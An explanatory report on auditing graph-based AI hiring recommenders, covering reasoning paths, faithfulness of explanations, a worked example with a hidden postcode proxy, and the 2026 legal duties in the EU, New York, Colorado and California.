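# Auditing AI hiring recommendations: what a traceable reasoning path can and cannot show

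## How a graph-based recommender matches applicants to jobs and shows a path

A hiring recommender is software that compares applicants with a vacancy, gives each applicant a numerical score, and ranks them by score. An employer then draws up a shortlist from the top of the ranking or from everyone whose score reaches a set threshold. Some recommenders also suggest vacancies to job seekers.

Some of these systems store data about people, skills and jobs as a network of facts. They can then show a chain of connections alongside a score, for instance that an applicant has a skill the job requires. In one respect, this chain is easier to check than a percentage alone, because a recruiter can look for the skill in the CV. It is harder to find out whether the chain also explains the score.

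### Who uses the score

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes how automated recruitment usually works in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). An applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. If a score falls below the threshold, the system may reject the application before a recruiter sees it.

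Employers mostly use this matching step early in hiring, before applicants meet anybody, and often for jobs that attract many applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 roles in its yearly apprentice and graduate drive. The regulator had earlier audited firms that build such tools. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), covers sourcing tools, which search a database of profiles for people who fit a vacancy, screening tools, which score incoming applications and CVs, and selection tools, which assess people through games, tests or interviews. Graph-based matching mostly does sourcing and screening.

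Strictly speaking, the software only recommends. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "decision" for an act that allocates something, and treats a recommendation as a mere suggestion that someone should make that decision. In hiring, a recommendation can in practice settle the outcome. Employers told the ICO that their hiring managers review the scores on a dashboard and pick candidates by hand, but the regulator's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low scorers. In one of its case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicks the button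 to reject them.

The company that supplies a recommender is its provider, and the employer or agency that uses it is the deployer. The people who read its output want different things from it. *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2023) gives the example of a high salary, which is a good reason to show a candidate but useless to the company, since it would pay that salary to anyone it hired. The researchers interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two hiring managers. Candidates preferred a brief text that let them judge a match quickly. Recruiters wanted a longer text that gave them talking points for persuading both sides, and hiring managers preferred a picture of the graph. Six interviews can't establish what recruiters in general like, but the conflict of purposes is easy to believe. An auditor or regulator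 needs to establish whether the explanation is right, and talking points don't help with that.

Applicants understandably want reasons for the scores they receive. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its report, *Humanless Resources?*, says that identical submissions received different scores on both platforms, and that the differences on Talenteria were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Neither platform explained much about how it scored CVs.

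### Graphs, links and paths

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes joined by labelled links. The nodes are things such as people, skills, jobs, employers and places. Each link is one fact with three parts: a starting node, a relation and an end node, as in "applicant, has skill, bookkeeping". Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025) built the graph for *OKRA*, a job recommender for both candidates and companies, by turning ordinary database tables into links. For example, a row in the table of candidates' skills became one "has skill" fact.

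Other links connect skills to one another. In *JobMatchAI*, Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) took "related to" links from ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations, and added a table of synonyms they compiled by hand. A candidate who knows Kubernetes can then match a job that asks for "container orchestration", the general term for what Kubernetes does.

Graphs also contain information unrelated to skill. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn graph with 763 million nodes and 12.3 billion links. Some links connect people and jobs to attributes, including geographic location, title, company, seniority and skills. Others record past behaviour, such as a member applying for a job or a candidate accepting a recruiter's message. A model using the graph can therefore draw on where a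 person is and what earlier applicants did, as well as what the person can do.

A graph also leaves out many skills. *LinkSAGE* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier LinkedIn system that covered a billion members, who listed an average of 17 or 18 skills each. The engineers kept only the skills that a separate model rated most relevant, an average of 1.2 per member. In JobMatchAI, 94% of the skills the CV parser extracts are correct, but it finds only 12% of the skills in the CVs. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that the applicant lacks the skill.

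A reasoning path is a chain of links from an applicant to a vacancy, and its length is the number of links. A path may follow a link in either direction. The shortest useful path has two links, one from the applicant to a skill and one from that skill to a vacancy that requires it. A four-link example from the 2023 interviews connects a job seeker to the role of administrative commissioner, that role to assistant, assistant to secretary, and secretary to the vacancy. The middle two links depend on one occupation being close enough to another to count, so each adds another possible error.

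The graph usually contains many paths between the same two nodes, so a system has to choose which one to show the user and put it into words. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from film recommendation. The system picks a path that links the viewer to a new film through an actress in a film they have already seen, then fills in a template such as "because it involves the actress you saw in that other film". In hiring, the sentence would name a skill or an earlier job. Some systems have a language model write the sentence instead.

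### From a neighbourhood to a score

Some recommenders use a calculation simple enough to redo by hand. JobMatchAI's score is a weighted sum of six factors, with these default weights: skill match (0.35), experience (0.25), location (0.15), salary (0.10), text similarity (0.10) and company fit (0.05). Users can change the weights with sliders, and the system then recalculates the scores. To reproduce a score, an auditor therefore needs the six factor values and the weights in force at the time.

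A graph neural network works differently. It is a model that computes each node's representation, a list of numbers, from the node's neighbours and scores matches from the result. The version in LinkSAGE goes roughly as follows:

1. Every node starts with some numbers that describe it.
2. For a given applicant, the model collects the neighbouring nodes, such as skills, job titles and former employers.
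3. It passes each neighbour's numbers through a function that it learned in training, and averages the results. The average is the applicant's representation.
4. It does the same for the vacancy.
5. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is the score.

The last operation is a dot product. For example, the dot product of (2, 1) and (3, 4) is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Real lists are longer, and LinkedIn's later system uses 200 numbers per node. Repeating the collecting step adds information from nodes two or more links away, because each neighbour's representation already includes information from its own neighbours.

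A common variant replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

representation of *i* = sum over neighbours *n* of α(*i*, *n*) × *f*(features of *n*)

Here *f* is the learned function, and α(*i*, *n*) is an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily the model weights one input relative to others. Schellingerhout and colleagues point out in *OKRA* that attention weights do not distinguish a link that raised the score from one that lowered it, yet interfaces often display these weights as if they measured importance.

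The recommender's learned parts are trained on past pairs of people and jobs, each with a label. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. For job recommendations at LinkedIn, a positive label means that the member applied, and a negative one means that the member skipped or dismissed the job. One of the two datasets behind OKRA came from a company's own matching records, with labels ranging from rejection to a successful hire. A high score therefore means that the pair resembles earlier pairs that ended in an application or a hire. The labels reflect how well the person would do the job only indirectly, if at all.

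Averaging blends a skill, a former employer and a location into one list of numbers, leaving an auditor no separate value for the contribution of, say, the bookkeeping path. The model produces a score without a path, so the designers have to obtain the path by some further means. Balloccu and colleagues warn that a path selected after the recommendation is made often does not match how the model decided.

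### The worked example: Ana and Ben

In an invented example, Ana applies for a job as a payroll accountant. The recommender finds three paths connecting her to the job and gives each a strength. She has a required skill, bookkeeping (0.30), she once held a related job as a payroll clerk (0.25), and she lives in the same postcode as someone previously hired for a similar job (0.35). The strengths add up to a score of 0.90, which is above the shortlist threshold of 0.70, so Ana is shortlisted. The recruiter's screen shows only the skill path and the earlier-job path.

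Ben applies for the same post. He has the skill and the related job but not the postcode connection, so he scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and the system rejects him. Ana and Ben are among 100 applicants, all of whom have both the skill path and the earlier-job path.

| Path from applicant to vacancy | Strength | Ana | Ben | On Ana's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has bookkeeping, which the vacancy requires | 0.30 | yes | yes | shown |
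| Held a job related to the post | 0.25 | yes | yes | shown |
| Same postcode as a past hire for a similar post | 0.35 | yes | no | not shown |
| Score (threshold 0.70) | | 0.90 | 0.55 | |

To keep the example simple, the score is just the sum of the path strengths. Among real systems, JobMatchAI's formula comes closest to this, although its terms are broad factors rather than single paths. A graph neural network does not produce such a list of strengths.

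Complicated models can also have additive breakdowns, usually as post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the score. Tajouri and colleagues show one for a loan applicant: a base value of 0.4, plus 0.2 for low income, plus 0.3 for recent defaults, minus 0.1 for a stable job, giving an estimated default risk of 0.8. This looks like Ana's sum, but Ana's recommender actually adds those three numbers to get her score, whereas the loan model may use a much more complicated calculation that the breakdown only summarises.

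### Three questions about one path

A recruiter who reads that Ana has bookkeeping skills and that the vacancy requires them could easily assume that this one line answers three separate questions.

Whether the statement is true depends on Ana and the vacancy, not on the model. The recruiter may be unable to check it, however, because a link can exist in the graph without appearing in any document the recruiter has seen. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants became confused when an explanation mentioned work experience that was in the database but not in the CV. The experience may have been real, but the participants could not tell where the information had come from.

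A path that actually produced the score is usually called faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Balloccu and colleagues use "path faithfulness" to mean that every link in a displayed path exists in the graph, which is a question of the path's truth. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the 2020 paper suggests that this may be the worst combination. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons, and wrongly believes that the account describes what the model did.

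A displayed path can be false but still faithful to how the model scored the applicant. For example, a parser may misread a CV and add a skill the applicant has never had, and the model may then use that link in its score. A path can also be true but unfaithful, as when the system displays a real qualification that had no influence on the score.

A path may explain a score without justifying the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites a distinction between the two, in which an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" Tajouri and colleagues ask for more than correctness, saying that a justification gives reasons that aim to make the decision acceptable. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that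 people affected by a decision want to know why the outcome is right as well as how it came about, and that a description of the mechanism does not tell them why it is right.

A path can be true and faithful and still give a bad reason for recommending someone. If a model raised an applicant's score because she went to the same school as the firm's founder, a path that showed this would be accurate, but few people would accept it as grounds for an interview. Bookkeeping is much more relevant to a payroll accountant's job. But to judge that, someone has to know what payroll accountants do and decide which criteria an employer may fairly apply, and a record of the model's arithmetic contains neither the knowledge nor the decision.

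## Set out what the audit must establish and what evidence to ask for

The main laws on automated hiring deal with how often an employer selects people from different groups, whether a person really makes the decision, what a rejected applicant can find out, and which records companies must keep. None of them mentions reasoning paths, so an auditor has to work out for each duty whether a path is evidence that it has been met. A path usually provides part of the evidence needed, but for some duties it provides none.

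### Which rules apply in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software, since July 2023. California's Civil Rights Council extended the state's employment discrimination rules to automated hiring systems from October 2025. Colorado's new act and California's privacy rules on automated decisions both start on 1 January 2027.

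The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* moves the start to 2 December 2027, so press accounts that still give August 2026 are out of date. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national supervisory bodies were running late. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

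It is harder to tell whether Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation, applies yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and the exceptions to it. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and that chapter is not among the exceptions, so read literally, the article already applies. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that makes a hiring system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that an annex to the Act already lists hiring systems as high-risk, and an employer could reply that the list has no legal effect yet. Both readings seem arguable, so an employer would be wise to have an explanation ready.

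Colorado's position is also unsettled. The Colorado General Assembly replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The recruitment writer Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, notes that the rules are not yet final and that a court order has put enforcement on hold. The order comes from a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes an order of 27 April 2026 in that case, but it concerned the 2024 act, so it is uncertain how much it protects employers under the new one.

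The Attorney General has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months.

### Whether the tool disadvantages a group

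Local Law 144 covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgment. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Ana's prospective employer meets this definition because it automatically rejects everyone who scores below 0.70.

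Such an employer must have had a bias audit by an independent auditor within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The audit is based on impact ratios, each of which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. These are calculated for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Ana's bookkeeping path can't be used to calculate them because selection rates require data on everyone who applied, including their sex and ethnicity, which the path does not contain.

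Paths are more useful for checking another part of the law, which requires employers to tell candidates at least ten business days in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will use. Suppose the notice in Ana's case mentions only skills and experience. The two paths on the recruiter's screen would match the notice, but the full list of three would show that the notice had left out the postcode.

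California's civil rights rules prohibit employers from using an automated system that discriminates against applicants, including through a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. In a dispute, the quality, scope and date of any bias testing count as evidence, and so does a lack of testing. A reasoning path could directly reveal a possible proxy, which an impact ratio can't do. In the worked example, the obvious candidate is the link to a past hire's postcode, which the system does not display. Even if the auditor obtained that path, they would still have to find out whether the postcode link is less common in some ethnic groups than in others.

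The best-known lawsuit on this subject, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against a provider of software that employers use to screen applicants. The plaintiffs say Workday discriminated against them by race, age and disability. They mainly argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages one group. In May 2025 the federal court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim on age. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that this let Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff, notify other applicants and invite them to join. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as HR Dive reports, but the judge let the claim go ahead.

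*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) summarises the court's ruling of 22 June 2026 on a further motion to dismiss. Claims under California's employment discrimination law survived because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The judge held that Workday can be directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. She also allowed allegations that hiring algorithms detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out on that basis. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them.

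These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and the court has not found that Workday's tools discriminate. The case still matters to an auditor because it makes a provider's own design choices a possible source of liability. If a recommender's graph linked an applicant to "career break", an auditor would want to know how the model used that link, even if no recruiter saw it.

Bloomberg Government notes that private lawsuits have also become more important in the United States because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

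### Whether the score influenced the decision

Colorado's act applies if a tool's output materially influences a decision. The act defines this as being more than a trivial factor in the decision and affecting the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, a rank, score or recommendation is presumed to have had this influence if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision, so the employer has to show that it did not.

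In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't rebut it. Evidence is useful if it shows that the manager independently analyzed substantial information other than the tool's output, had enough time, authority and expertise to do so, or made decisions that went against the output.

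A path is part of the tool's output, so even a recruiter who reads Ana's two paths carefully has seen only that output. The recruiter gets independent evidence by following the bookkeeping path back to Ana's CV and asking her about it in an interview. The employer needs a record of that check, and a log showing that someone opened the explanation panel would not be enough.

An earlier version of the rules, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), made the same distinction based on whether the person deciding saw the primary evidence or only the output. Under that version, a factor is not trivial merely because others counted for more. Crenshaw wanted the Attorney General to narrow the presumption to match the wording of the act.

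Ben's rejection is simpler. If the software rejects everyone below 0.70 and no recruiter looks at his application, the presumption may not apply, because it depends on a review. The presumption also isn't needed, since the score alone determined the outcome.

California's privacy rules, by contrast, cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A large employer whose recruiters do all this falls outside California's privacy rules, but Colorado initially presumes that the same employer is covered and requires it to produce its evidence.

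Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An auditor would want to see how often reviewers disagree with the system and whether they catch deliberately planted errors. A reasoning path gives reviewers something specific to check, but it can also make a poor recommendation look well founded. Only an experiment with reviewers can show which effect is stronger.

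### What a rejected applicant can find out

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

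The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A path that was generated separately and only looks reasonable does not describe the procedure that was applied. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For Ben, this would mean telling him that he would have scored 0.90 instead of 0.55 with Ana's postcode. His bookkeeping path does not show this, since he has the path and was still rejected.

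The access right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. So a provider can't assume its score falls outside the rule just because someone at the employer clicks to confirm the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

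Article 86 of the AI Act gives applicants the right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It also covers decisions a person made based on the system's output, if they have significant adverse effects. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where the two overlap. A faithful reasoning path could form part of the explanation, which would also need to include the score, the threshold, and whatever the recruiter contributed.

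In Colorado, a rejected applicant receives a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can also ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. Colorado law also lets applicants correct inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Where commercially reasonable, they can have a person reconsider the decision. Ben's data are accurate, so this review is his best option.

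The act requires the person who conducts that review to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The largest single difference between Ben and Ana is the missing postcode link, worth 0.35. A reviewer who sees only the displayed paths would learn that Ben has the skill and the related job, but not why he scored so low. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 45 days to complete the review and prohibit using AI to assist with it.

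California's privacy rules let applicants find out the tool's purpose, how it processed their information to produce the output, and how the business used that output. The National Law Review also lists the role the output played in the final decision. Businesses must normally also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for hiring tools used solely to assess ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would have trouble explaining why Ana gained 0.35 points from where she lives. The full list of paths would be strong evidence against the employer's claim to the exception.

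*Kistler v. Eightfold* could create another way to obtain an applicant's score. Eightfold AI sells a hiring platform that rates applicants. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' argument that the platform's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the argument succeeds, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors. The plaintiffs also say that Eightfold compiled their data without the required disclosures or consent, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

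The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court. Eightfold moved to dismiss it in April 2026, and the court had not ruled by the end of that month. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's defence that it supplies software that analyses information consumers provide, for employers' internal use, and is not a consumer reporting agency. The dispute is partly about where the data come from. An auditor of a graph-based system can investigate that by tracing every link to its source, such as the application form, a public profile or another employer's records.

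### The duties side by side

| Duty | Question for the audit | Evidence needed | What a path adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: yearly bias audit | Does the tool select some groups less often, or score them lower? | Results for all applicants, with sex and race or ethnicity | Nothing about the rates. It may suggest a cause |
| California civil rights rules: no discrimination | Does a permitted feature act as a proxy? | All paths, group data, bias tests | Can expose a suspect feature if the list is complete |
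| EU AI Act: human oversight | Can the reviewer recognise and overrule a bad recommendation? | Training, authority, override records, trials with planted errors | Something to check, and possibly false confidence |
| EU AI Act: logs | Can an auditor reconstruct what happened? | Time-stamped inputs, outputs and versions | Nothing, unless the log includes the paths |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: explanation | What was the system's role, and what were the main elements of the decision? | Score, threshold, reviewer's reasons, basis of the score | Part of the answer, if faithful |
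| GDPR: access | How did the system actually use this person's data? | The scoring procedure and the effect of changing the data | Part of the answer, if faithful |
| Colorado: material influence | Did the score affect the decision? | What else the reviewer examined, for how long, and with what authority | Very little, because the path is also output |
| Colorado: disclosure and review | What role did the tool play, and what were the principal factors? | Data sources, all important factors, primary evidence | Some of the factors, or all if nothing important is missing |
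| California privacy rules: access and appeal | How did the tool produce this output, and does it assess only ability? | Parameters, output, use of the output, tests of the tool | Can show that the score uses something other than ability |

### Records to request before testing

The laws require companies to keep some of this evidence, but for different periods. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Colorado employers must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after a decision. California's civil rights rules set the period at four years and cover an automated system's input and output data.

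None of these laws mentions a snapshot of a knowledge graph or a list of paths that the system did not display. Colorado's act gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples of relevant records, and a provider could hand over both without making it possible to recalculate a single score. An auditor should therefore ask for the following by name, before any testing starts:

- **The model version and its settings.** These include the factor weights and the shortlist threshold in force on the day. If users can adjust the weights, as in JobMatchAI, two recruiters can get different scores from the same model.
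- **The graph as it stood when the system made the decision**, with the source and date of every link. If the employer later hires someone from Ben's postcode for a similar post, Ben gains the third path, and a fresh calculation would give him 0.90. The auditor would then be unable to reproduce his rejection.
- **All candidate paths, with their strengths if the system calculates any.** The auditor also needs the rule that determines which ones appear on the screen. For Ana, this is the difference between two paths worth 0.55 and three worth 0.90.
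- **What the recruiter saw**, as a stored screen or the exact text. An interface update can change the explanation without changing the model.
- **The scores, ranks and paths of rejected applicants**, including people whom the software rejected before anyone opened their application.
- **Reviewer logs.** They should cover who opened which application and when, which documents they read, what they decided, and whether they went against the recommendation.
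- **The provider's own tests, known limitations and notices of changes.** In Colorado, developers must give employers much of this, and must tell them if they withhold information needed for the employer's disclosures.

The audit should also record who made each choice, because in a Colorado discrimination case the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to their share in the violation, and the act voids contract terms that would shift that liability between them. In the worked example, the provider may have designed the postcode path while the employer chose the threshold of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.50, Ben would have been shortlisted despite the missing path.

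Data on ethnicity, disability or health need separate arrangements, because many employers don't collect them or keep them apart from applications. In the EU, the GDPR also restricts their use. The EU has now extended from providers to deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. This exception applies only when strictly necessary and comes with safeguards, so an auditor can't treat it as general permission to collect data on ethnicity.

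### What the auditor can test with each level of access

An auditor who receives only outputs has a file of applications, scores, displayed paths and decisions. The auditor can compare the displayed facts with CVs and, if the file includes the applicants' groups, calculate selection rates. The file can also show that an explanation is incomplete. For example, Ana and Ben have the same two displayable paths but their scores differ by 0.35, so something else must separate them. The file does not identify what that is, and Ana and Ben probably differ in dozens of ways, including postcode.

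With query access, the auditor can submit applications and read the resulting scores. The auditor can then resubmit Ben's application, changing only the postcode to Ana's. The score rises from 0.55 to 0.90, which shows that the postcode makes the difference, but the auditor still doesn't know why. The model might favour the area in general, or it might use a link to one particular past hire, as it does here.

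Testing changed applications also has practical limits. An application with 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ possible versions, or 1,048,576, so the auditor has to choose which changes to try and may never think of changing the postcode. Some systems also give different scores to identical applications, as Privacy International found, so the auditor first has to submit the unchanged application several times to see how much the score varies by itself. Finally, queries normally go to the current model and graph, which may not be the ones used to reject Ben in the spring.

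With full access, the auditor has the model, the code and the stored graph, and can run them together. The auditor should first reproduce the original scores. If Ana's stored data do not give 0.90, the files are incomplete or come from a different version, and later results would be weak evidence about her case. Once the scores match, the auditor can remove a single link from the graph and recalculate, list the paths the interface left out, and read the code that chooses between them.

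Some models are hard to explain even with full access. In the worked example, the auditor would find three numbers and their sum, but a graph neural network has no such sum. The auditor can still delete the bookkeeping link and measure the change in score. Nobody can do this reliably from outside, because deleting the word "bookkeeping" from a CV may alter several links at once.

Few laws give a private auditor this much access. Colorado's act expressly protects source code, model weights and other trade secrets, even when it requires reviewers to understand the principal factors. Employers who want a thorough audit should therefore write the access into the contract before they buy the system. A provider that refuses to release its model could still run the auditor's tests on its own computers while the auditor watches, but the auditor would need a way to confirm that the provider was running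 the right version.

### Why the provider should not choose the data

In the worked example, all 100 applicants have both the bookkeeping path and the earlier-job path, so neither path distinguishes the shortlisted applicants from the rejected ones. Suppose the provider gives the auditor a sample containing only successful recommendations. The explanations would look excellent because each shows two relevant reasons, but the auditor couldn't tell from the sample that the rejected applicants had the same two paths. Leaving out those applicants could mislead the auditor even if the provider falsified nothing.

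A provider can also select favourable employers, months or types of job, perhaps without intending to. Pooling data from several employers can also hide a problem at one workplace. New York City's rules let an employer rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This is sensible for a small company with few applicants.

Local Law 144 requires the auditor to be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop or use the tool or has a financial interest in it. But an independent auditor who receives a hand-picked file still relies on the provider's selection, and most auditors can't ask a judge to order disclosure. In the Workday case, the parties needed a court order on what the company had to disclose about bias testing and applicant data, as Maatman and colleagues mention.

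An auditor can avoid this by drawing a random sample from the employer's own complete list of applicants, and only then asking the provider for those people's scores and paths. The number of scores should also match the number of applications. If the employer received 100 applications and the provider has scores for 93, somebody has to account for the other seven, who may be the applicants whose CVs the software could not read.

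## Find out how the path was produced

Ana's screen shows that she has bookkeeping skills, which the vacancy requires. At least five procedures could have produced this same line. Some use the path directly in the ranking, while others score Ana first and then use a second program to find a path to display.

The usual labels are little help in telling these apart. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies knowledge graph paths as post-hoc explanations. *Explainable person–job recommendations* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 85 studies, groups knowledge graphs with attention weights as model-level explanations. Each classification fits some systems, so an auditor has to ask for the algorithm.

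### A path searched for after scoring

In the simplest version, the recommender computes a score from the whole graph, and a separate search then finds a short chain linking the applicant to the vacancy. This path proves only that the graph contains such a chain.

Better versions consult the model during the search. Xu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *PAGSL*, built one for academic social networks, where the system suggests researchers to follow. Once the model has scored a pair, the search works like this:

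1. Collect the nodes within two links of the pair.
2. Delete dead ends, meaning nodes with a single link, and repeat until none are left.
3. Give every remaining link an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. Tune the weights so that the trained model still predicts a match when each link counts only in proportion to its weight.
4. Grade the possible paths and keep the shortest ones with the highest grades.
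5. Raise the weights of the links on those paths, lower the rest, and go back to step 3.
6. When the weights settle, show the shortest path along the top links.

Step 3 ties the path to the model, but steps 4 and 5 pull it towards what reads well. The grade is:

path grade = sum over links of (log of the link's weight − log of the connectedness of the node it leads to)

The second term penalises nodes with many links. Suppose an applicant has two skills that the vacancy requires, one with 100 links in the graph and the other with 5. The more common skill gets the better grade only if the product of the weights along its path is more than 20 times that of the other path. Xu and colleagues have a good reason for the penalty, since most explanations would otherwise run through the same few famous researchers. In hiring, though, it would count against bookkeeping because all 100 applicants have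 that skill, regardless of its effect on Ana's score.

A search that prefers short paths could leave the postcode off the screen without anyone having decided to hide it. Bookkeeping connects Ana to the vacancy in two links, while the postcode route needs about four, from Ana to the postcode, then to the past hire, to that person's job and on to the vacancy.

Xu and colleagues prove that deleting dead ends never removes a possible path, but a dead end can still affect a score. A graph neural network averages over all of an applicant's neighbours, which might include a small former employer that nobody else in the graph has worked for. No path to the vacancy runs through that employer, so no path can show how it affected the score.

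Xian, Fu and colleagues raised the general objection in 2019, calling such paths "detached from the actual decision-making process" in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*. In *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (2022), Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues add that designers separate the two steps because exploring a large graph in full takes too much computing power.

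A provider with a search like PAGSL's can say at most that the links exist and that the model still predicted the match when it relied mostly on links the search had favoured. That still needs checking on the final path, because step 5 changes the weights for presentation.

### A path walked by a trained agent

Xian and colleagues wanted the same process to produce both the recommendation and its path. Their system, Policy-Guided Path Reasoning (PGPR), recommends Amazon products. It is now mainly of historical interest, but many later designs descend from it. Its "agent", a small neural network, starts at a customer and picks which link to follow next. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely.

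1. Training first gives every node and relation a list of 100 numbers, such that things linked in the graph get a high score together.
2. The agent starts at a customer and follows up to three links. At each node it chooses from at most 250 links that look promising for that customer.
3. If it ends at a product, it earns a reward between 0 and 1, based on the customer's score with that product. If it ends anywhere else, it earns nothing.
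4. In use, the system keeps the most probable choices at each step. On three of the four datasets it kept 25, then 5, then 1, which makes 125 walks per customer.
5. If several walks reach the same product, the system shows the most probable one.
6. It ranks the products by reward.

The customer–product score behind the reward is:

score = (customer + "purchased") · product + the product's own bias

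The dot stands for a dot product, and the bias is a number learned in training for each item. The formula does not include the path. If an agent reached the payroll job from Ana once through bookkeeping and once through the postcode, both paths would earn the same reward, and the recruiter would see the one the agent was more likely to take.

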